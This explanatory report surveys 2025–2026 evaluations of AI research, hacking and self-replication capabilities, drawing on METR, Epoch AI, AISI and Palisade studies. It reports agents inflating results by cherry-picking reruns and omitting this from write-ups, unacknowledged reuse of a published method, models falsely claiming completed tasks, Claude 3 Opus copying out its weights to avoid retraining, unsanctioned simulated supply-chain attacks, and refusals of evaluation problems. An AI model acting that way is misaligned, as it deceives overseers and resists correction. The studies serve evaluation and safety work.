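METR had used a similar mixture of tasks in September, when it tested Opus 5.5 before the model's release. It had ten business days of access and used five tasks (METR, 2026). One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another used a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Capability tests can't answer the second question by themselves, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI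 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, much of which Anthropic redacted.

Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check. The change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is therefore too little evidence to calculate a growth rate like METR's for time horizons.

### Rebuilding whole programs

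MirrorCode has some of the most impressive results on long software tasks. Epoch AI concludes from it that AI can rebuild entire programs. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit that Epoch AI estimates would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week. Even the low estimate is five times the length at which METR's old tasks stopped giving reliable measurements. At METR's minimum contractor rate, 80 hours would cost $4,000, compared with $251 for the agent.

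To have a time horizon of 80 hours, Opus 4.7 would have to succeed about half the time on varied tasks of that length. This result doesn't show that, because MirrorCode covers only one kind of work. METR has suggested that agents do better on MirrorCode than on METR's own Time Horizon 1.1 tasks because MirrorCode gives them a precise specification to check their work against, because AI companies already train models on similar tasks, or both.

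### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can carry out a whole research project. According to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips researchers use to train models) and no internet access. The agents had to invent a post-training technique, which is a way to improve a model that has already learned from a large body of text, and it had to beat a strong existing baseline.

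Epoch AI then compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes.

By a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline. But the method made training much slower, and some of the gain came from repeating runs until one turned out well. Epoch AI corrected for both and put the figure at 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods the model knew. Fable 5's figure was 2%, effectively no improvement.

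Both agents exaggerated their results by rerunning nearly identical training runs. Picking the best of several runs can make a useless method look good. If its scores vary at random with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. According to the transcripts, both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye aren't sure how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. In any case, a person would have to check all the work, which removes some of the benefit of automating it.

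Epoch AI also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither model matched the paper's result, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. So besides lacking ideas of their own, the agents struggled to carry out an existing one.

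These early results come from a single technique, and the comparison is demanding. SDPO is a published success, and many human researchers with 3,000 GPU hours would probably also fail to invent something as good. The agents fell well short of good published research, but the test did not compare them with typical researchers given the same resources.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the narrower skill of deciding what experiments to run on a given problem and what to conclude from them. The model under test receives one of eight machine-learning problems, with data and a way to score trial solutions. It describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always based on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single GPU and reports the result. The model then chooses the next experiment. It has 40 hours of GPU time, and its final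 score comes from test data it never sees.

Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant research first, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The best human attempt at each problem became the expert baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

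compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs to reach a score / GPU hours the model needs to reach the same score

If the expert finishes with a score of 80 after 40 hours and the model passes 80 after 16 hours, the model's multiplier is 40 / 16 = 2.5. The full 40 hours count for whichever side finishes behind, even if it found its best solution earlier. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times on each problem and combined the results using geometric means.

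| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76 to 3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1, the expert level. The intervals are wide because a model's multiplier often varies greatly between problems. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, including the coding agent and GPU time, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so a larger budget might widen its lead.

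The growth rate depends on the measure. Among leading models, the compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). But final scores relative to the experts', regardless of how quickly the model reached them, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration.

Both trends can be real if progress slows towards the end of a run. Suppose an expert needs the last 20 of the 40 hours to raise a score from 95 to 100. A slightly better model might reach 100 in 20 hours, which gives a multiplier of 2, and still finish on only 103. When progress slows like this, a model that scores only slightly higher can save a great deal of time.

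The choice of measure strongly affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, a published model of how AI might develop, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, since it assumes the skill grows as fast in real AI research as it does on eight small problems.

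### How both findings can hold

An agent can choose experiments better than experts and still fail to invent a training method, because the two tests measure different skills.

| | TasteVal | InnovationEval |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The best score on a given problem | A new technique that beats a strong baseline |
| Who writes the code | A separate coding agent | The agent under test |
| GPU time per attempt | 40 hours | 3,000 hours |
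| Human comparison | The best expert on the same budget | A successful published technique |
| Main result | Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as experts | GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human gain, Fable 5 2% |

The most important difference is probably originality. Jaffe and Sherburn used Fable 5 to classify 540 of the models' final TasteVal solutions. Some only adjusted a known recipe, some combined known components, and a few changed the structure of a component. None of these solutions contained a structural component that was new to the research literature, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs.

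The human experts didn't invent anything by this standard either. Of their solutions, 72% combined known components, 20% adjusted a known recipe and 8% changed the structure of a component. A model can therefore beat them by finding a good combination sooner. InnovationEval required something new, and GPT-5.6 Sol made only a little progress by reusing older methods.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, found much the same when it had agents try to improve a model's training step by step without internet access. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the best solutions used techniques similar to those already published.

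The coding agent in TasteVal probably doesn't explain the difference between the two tests. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it wrote and ran its own code, compared with 0.84 when it only chose the experiments. The choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference either. Owen and Bye's account doesn't include Opus 5.5, but Fable 5.1 took both tests. Fable 5.1's estimated multiplier on TasteVal was above the expert level, yet it could not reproduce SDPO's result even though it had probably seen the paper.

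Models also seemed to handle random variation poorly in both tests. In the TasteVal transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. In InnovationEval, agents repeated runs but used the variation to inflate their results. TasteVal rewards this less, because a solution that looks good by luck on the visible data will usually score lower on the hidden test data.

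### Why checkable tasks improve sooner

Many of these results fit a common explanation that models improve soonest at tasks where they can quickly find out whether they succeeded. Quick feedback could help during training, when developers use reinforcement learning to strengthen behaviour that earns a reward. A program can score huge numbers of coding attempts automatically, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction works. Quick feedback could also help during the task itself, because an agent with a reliable score can make a change, see whether it helped, and try again.

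Two studies from a fellowship programme at Anthropic offer some support. Both concern AI safety research, but the agents received very different feedback. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, that public benchmarks can measure. The agents could train a model for about half an hour, check its scores and try again. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used during development, so the agents had not just learned to exploit the original scores.

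*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead asked models which of two research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. The sampling error on 92 pairs is about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than chance. *TASTE* scored answers against the researchers' preferences rather than the outcomes of the proposed projects, so some of the disagreements could be mistakes by the researchers.

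The two studies used different models and tasks, so feedback is not the only possible reason for the gap. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of feedback more directly by repeating four TasteVal problems without telling the models how they would be scored or showing them scores as they worked.

| Model | Multiplier with scores | Multiplier without scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
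| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

Removing the scores roughly halved both multipliers. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant, and the comparison was somewhat unfair because the human experts could see their scores. Still, the drops are consistent with agents relying on feedback while they work.

The same experiment does not support the idea that progress is slower without feedback. The older and newer models lost a similar proportion of their efficiency, so the newer model's advantage was about as large with or without feedback. Both models partly made up for the missing information by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen as a likely match for the hidden data, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data. Results on that set-aside data often predicted the final scores poorly. Getting better at building such tests could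 help models with tasks that don't come with a score.

InnovationEval is further evidence that feedback isn't enough. The agents it tested could measure whether a new technique worked, and had far more GPU time than those in TasteVal, but still failed. Originality seems to be a separate obstacle. METR's evaluation-design task also shows that models can improve on work whose results people have to judge.

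The evidence supports the explanation better as an account of what models do well now than as a prediction of where progress will be slow. It would be risky for a company to assume that models won't be able to do work requiring judgement for years just because they were weaker at it in 2026.

### Models without a published measurement

METR has not published a time horizon for every important model. While Time Horizon 1.1 was still its current collection, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without one. METR has limited capacity and tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. It publishes a horizon only once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. A missing figure therefore doesn't mean that a model is weak. Opus 4.7, for example, had no published horizon but rebuilt gotree.

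Tests of the strongest models may not produce a usable number, as happened when METR tested Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that METR still judged Sol to be below the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

Tests of originality stop working once the answer is in a model's training data. Epoch AI couldn't measure whether GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1 could have invented SDPO, since both had probably been trained on the paper. To test newer models, it will need techniques published after their training data ends. Refusals can also leave gaps in the results. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to work on one of the eight TasteVal problems, so Jaffe and Sherburn calculated those two models' results from the other seven.

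The most serious gap is in testing models that companies use internally before release or never release. These models may be the first to speed up AI research substantially, but Kinniment and colleagues' update covers only public models. Outsiders can test internal models only when a company gives them access, as four companies did for METR's Frontier Risk Report.

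## What outside tests show about hacking and self-replication

Hacking is easier to score than most AI research because an attack either works or fails. Agents have improved at hacking very quickly. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025. By December 2026, two OpenAI models could take over a simulated company network that AISI had made hard to attack. Evaluators know much less about self-replication, because they can test its parts but cannot safely let an agent attempt the whole thing.

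### Single challenges

The simplest hacking test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the agent must exploit a weakness in a small target to retrieve a flag. The UK AI Security Institute grades its challenges by the experience a person would need to solve them.

| Level | Security experience needed |
|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little or none, but some technical skill |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years |
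| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years |
| Expert | At least 10 years |

The best models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time in late 2023 and about half the time two years later. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded at expert-level challenges 73% of the time, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

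These scores depend on how well testers draw out a model's abilities. Two weeks of work on one leading model's scaffold raised its success rate on AISI's development tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed.

A single hacking challenge leaves out much of what makes a real attack hard. The agent knows that the target has a weakness, which a real attacker doesn't know, and nobody is trying to stop it. It also doesn't have to choose among many machines, or use what it finds on one to get into the next.

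### AISI's cyber time horizons

AISI also calculates time horizons from short, self-contained hacking tasks, using an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes under those conditions.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. At the slower rate, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes in a year, and at the faster rate to about 94 minutes.

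Some of this apparent acceleration may come from the choice of starting date. The newer estimate begins in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while the eight-month trend in AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report goes back to early 2023. METR's doubling times also get shorter when the trend starts later. But the 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results since late 2024. The two organisations used different tasks, so the fast growth is probably not specific to either set.

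Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed far above the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Its tasks were too easy to settle this. Only six took people eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. AISI also had few human timings for any of them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

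AISI could still calculate a horizon for these models only because it limited their tokens. Without the limit, they succeed so often that their success rate doesn't fall far enough to calculate one. The limit also makes old and new models comparable, but it means that the horizon describes an agent with few tokens to use. Newer models gain the most from extra tokens, so the trend probably understates how fast agents are improving when they have as many as they can use. AISI later confirmed, in a summer 2026 blog post, that raising the limit changes how fast the most capable models appear to improve. The horizons are therefore useful for tracking progress, but evaluators should not use them as an upper bound on what a well-funded attacker could do.

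### Cyber ranges

A cyber range tests whether an agent can link many steps into one attack. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

The table combines AISI's results with those CAISI (2026) published from their joint test in July. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit used for the time horizons.

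| Model | Complete takeovers in 10 attempts | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | Not given |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Not given | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 | 17 |

Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. A model that succeeds three times in ten could plausibly have a true success rate from 7% to 65%, so the later version of Mythos Preview may not be twice as good as the first. The average number of steps completed is more informative for weaker models, because it shows progress even when no attempt succeeds.

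A failure on a range can also be hard to interpret. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed Cooling Tower, AISI's range for attacks on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, so its failure was little evidence of how well it could attack the industrial equipment. The later version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company network. They have no defenders or defensive software, and an agent is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The agent has to work out the layout itself, but the designers arranged the weaknesses in a chain, so a route always exists. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

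CAISI's July results suggest that taking over a weak network and building a difficult exploit require different skills. An exploit uses a software flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't. ExploitBench contains 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is running code of the attacker's choosing, which the most capable models achieved on an average of 20 flaws and Kimi K3 achieved on none. Yet Kimi K3 had taken over the weak network in The Last Ones once.

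### A network with no planted route

AISI worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the summer, had failed every time.

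The models found routes that AISI had not intended, which addresses one of the main objections to the earlier ranges. This also matters for defenders, because companies don't plant routes in their own networks. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the NCSC responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the range had stronger controls but no security team to notice and remove an intruder. Still, a range that one model never solves and its successor always solves gives very little warning. An inability argument based on Sol's failures would have held for only a few months.

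Safeguards offer less protection when a model is open-weight, because anyone can download and modify it. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model. In the July test, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from December, is consistent with that estimate. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer released its weights in November, performed about as well as Anthropic's June model on three new ranges with better security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

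None of these tests measures whether an agent would hack something unprompted. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. AISI's finding is a good reason not to treat the model's 0% result in OpenAI's own test of overstepping as evidence of a general improvement.

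### Mythos Preview outside the test environment

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. It gave the model to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing so they could secure their own software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many benchmarks and had caused no catastrophe.

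Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about the two skills. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval, 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Epoch AI also found two reasons why the models had looked equal. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. The gap became clear on newer, harder benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The index includes AISI's challenges and The Last Ones, so Epoch AI's finding does not independently confirm AISI's. However, one faulty test is unlikely to explain a gain that appears across so many benchmarks.

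No unsaturated benchmark existed for finding software flaws, so Epoch AI looked at real software. Companies record known flaws in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. This may be weaker evidence for Anthropic's claim than it appears, because Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending.

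The results for curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, support this explanation. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview found one more, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found flaws better than the earlier tools. However, one program checked unusually heavily is a poor guide to ordinary software, where more flaws remain. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw.

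Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws is unclear. Mythos Preview's advantage may lie mostly in judging which suspected flaws are real and serious, partly because it can try to exploit them. That would still save human reviewers a lot of time. The same model could therefore help attackers write better exploits and help defenders avoid false alarms.

### RepliBench and the parts of self-replication

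An agent copying itself across the internet would sometimes need to hack, but it would also need money, computers and a way to avoid shutdown. AISI's *RepliBench*, introduced in April 2025, breaks replication down with a form of fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a failure and work backwards through everything that must happen to cause it. AISI identified four abilities that replication requires and built 20 evaluations around them.

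| Ability | Example task | Main difficulty for models in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a simulated cloud provider | Passing identity checks |
| Obtaining weights (the trained network) | Copy a network's weights to another server | Getting past realistic security |
| Replicating onto computers | Install a copy that can then install another | Setting up a reliable copy from scratch |
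| Persistence | Build a system to control a group of machines | Keeping access to the machines |

The best model tested in early 2025 scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, or on nine when AISI used only the hardest versions. AISI gave credit if any of ten attempts succeeded. An agent that succeeds in only 7% of attempts has about a 52% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.93¹⁰), so even a very unreliable agent could score above 50%.

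Models sometimes failed for reasons other than a lack of ability. They claimed to have completed a task without doing anything, skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious, or refused after noticing that the environment was simulated.

The later rise from under 5% to over 60%, which AISI reported in December 2025, covers 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. Two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. In results from the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but still struggled to install copies of themselves and keep them running. AISI judged them unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions. Its blog listed no newer post on RepliBench as of late October 2026.

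### Hacking and copying in one run

The most important later test, by Palisade Research, combined the hacking and copying stages. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a vulnerable server that the researchers had built, copy a model and its scaffold onto it, and get the copy running. The results for three Claude models, excluding runs in which the model refused, show where the progress came from.

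| Model | Released | Gained full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 81% |

The oldest model already broke in on every attempt, so the improvement came entirely from the copying stage. AISI had found models weak at this stage in 2025, so its results may be out of date. GPT-5.4 refused more than half of its runs. It produced a working copy in 33% of the runs it did not refuse, or 15% of all runs.

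The Claude and GPT agents copied Qwen, an open-weight model that the researchers had supplied, because the developers of Claude and GPT keep those models' weights private. Qwen agents copied their own weights. In one demonstration, a small Qwen model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

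The servers were much easier targets than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, and stored login details where an intruder could find them. The researchers also gave the agents the servers' addresses and made sure the machines had suitable chips. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable machines like these would probably be the main obstacle on the real internet. The agents did not have to pay for anything or stay hidden, so the experiment hardly tested two of RepliBench's four abilities.

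### Why a perfect score would not be enough

AISI built RepliBench to support an argument that a model can't replicate itself, but that argument might not cover every route to replication. For instance, an agent could copy only its scaffold, without the weights, and keep using the original model through a stolen account.

An agent that passed a test of each stage of self-replication could still fail to complete the full process. If it has a 90% chance of completing each of four stages and cannot retry, its chance of completing all four is about 66% (0.9⁴). An agent that succeeded every time on every RepliBench task would avoid this problem within the benchmark, but the tasks are simplified versions of the real ones. In the real world, an agent would also have to carry money and passwords from one stage to the next, recover from surprises and remain undetected for long enough to matter.

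A perfect score would also not show that an agent was inclined to replicate. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025. Staged experiments show that an agent's behavior depends heavily on the situation. Air and colleagues cite one in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after further training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes another test, in which an automated process keeps shutting down services that the agent has deployed, giving it a reason to make copies elsewhere.

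Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known attacks than about agents spreading on their own initiative.

### Checking the tests against reality

Evaluators can check hacking tests against real software without harming anyone. A program's owner lets an agent search it for flaws, then confirms and fixes the ones it finds. AISI did this in 2026 with a staging version of its own research platform, a copy used for trying out changes. Over two weeks, its staff used several models to look for configuration mistakes, and found and fixed several real ones. The break-in at Hugging Face was an unintended check, because agents got into a real company's systems.

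An agent that finds a flaw for a cooperative owner has not shown that it could use the flaw against a defended network, and one break-in is weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed. But each new catalogue entry or repaired program adds evidence from outside the benchmark.

No safe test covers the whole process of self-replication. A full test would require an agent to pass a real identity check by deception, pay for real computers and keep a copy running while real defenders tried to remove it. If the agent succeeded, the evaluator would have caused the harm that the test was meant to predict. Palisade's experiment shows that researchers can safely test some of the stages together on machines they control, and AISI has proposed more realistic simulations of an AI company's security. The parts that depend on outsiders, such as banks, cloud companies and security teams, will remain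 the hardest to test.

Developers also have less reason to run these tests than before. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic has removed autonomous replication from the capability thresholds that trigger its stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's framework now treats it as a research topic that does not delay a release. Outside evaluators may therefore have to supply most of the evidence. AISI's stage-by-stage replication results are more than a year old.

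## Why test scores and real-world risk come apart

No evaluation fully reproduces the conditions an agent will face in real use, and the differences can distort a score in either direction. Tests of software and research skill often make agents look more useful than they are, mainly because a program scores the work. Safety tests are more likely to make agents look harmless, because they are short, small in scale, and usually cut off from the outside world.

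### Code that passes its tests

The invoice agent scores 1 when all twenty checks pass, but the company might still reject the repair because the code is hard to read or breaks something the checks don't cover. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all of the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs. METR then read 15 of the solutions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project as it stood.

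All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing solution, about a third of the time the original work took. Such a solution could still save time, although the estimates were rough and didn't come from the maintainers.

METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 code changes by five models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. METR found that they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

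That figure adjusts for the maintainers' own inconsistency. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 0.68. If an agent passes the tests on 70 of 100 tasks and the maintainers approve 34 of its solutions, its adjusted score is 34% / 0.68 = 50%, 20 points below its test score. In METR's results, the gap averaged 24 points.

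Some of the rejected changes had only style faults, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem. Better instructions could probably prevent many of the style faults. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. The results are good evidence that automatic scores can mislead, but the newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so they don't show how large the gap is for the models of late 2026.

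### Two rejected research papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that no program could score. In their method, called a shadow evaluation, an agent receives the central question of a good unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't have memorised the findings, and the authors have spent months on the same question.

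The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new tables of data differ from the data a model normally handles. For each paper, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional credit for GPUs.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The researchers had to fix only one software bug for them. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

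The agents' main problem was poor judgement. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small experiments, and then presented the negative results as findings. A separate AI reviewer never accepted a draft in any round of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research, and each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

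Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about the engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, which was too pessimistic. For the papers, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept".

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred approaches to the questions and knew that an AI had written the submissions. However, the verdicts were not close, and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems when the researchers repeated one experiment with it in Codex. The implications for AI companies are less clear because, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than improving a known score. An agent that can do all the engineering might speed up a laboratory considerably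 if people choose the questions and decide when to give up on an idea.

### Measuring whether AI makes people faster

METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the trial is now mainly of historical interest. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The experienced open-source developers in the trial had worked on their projects for five years on average, and mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

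METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, and METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Group | Effect of AI on time taken | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both follow-up intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks AI probably did speed these developers up, and by more than the raw figures suggest. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

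Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the others, so the total falls from 100 hours to 60, a saving of 40%. If the developer withholds the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will measure no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the selection bias worse. Some developers had begun running several agents at once, or doing other work while an agent was busy, so they found it hard to report how long each task took. METR described this kind of trial as "now unreliable" in its progress report for that winter.

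METR then used transcripts to estimate how much time seven of its technical staff had saved in January 2026 on tasks they did with Claude Code. METR (2026) put the saving at between about 1.5 and 13 times. The researcher who made the estimate treats it as a soft upper bound and thinks the true productivity multiplier is substantially lower. Doing the tasks they give an agent ten times faster doesn't mean that people produce ten times as much value.

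The other method was a survey of 349 technical workers, which METR (2026) ran between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The difference makes sense because AI also encourages people to do things that weren't worth doing before. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week by hand, but the dashboard may add little to the project.

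There are good reasons to doubt the size of these gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two, and was confident both had exaggerated.

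The survey respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, around when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The two groups were different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but the trial's participants had been just as sure that AI was helping them. AI probably speeds up experienced developers now, but none of these methods reliably measures how much.

### Are the tasks too unrealistic?

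In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's time horizons provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Part of the argument relies on five differences between METR's original tasks and real work, which Kwa and colleagues had themselves identified.

| Typical METR task | Much real work |
|---|---|
| A program scores the result | People judge it, partly by unwritten standards |
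| The agent works alone | Others have to be consulted or outcompeted |
| Resources are rarely tight | Time, money or computing power runs short |
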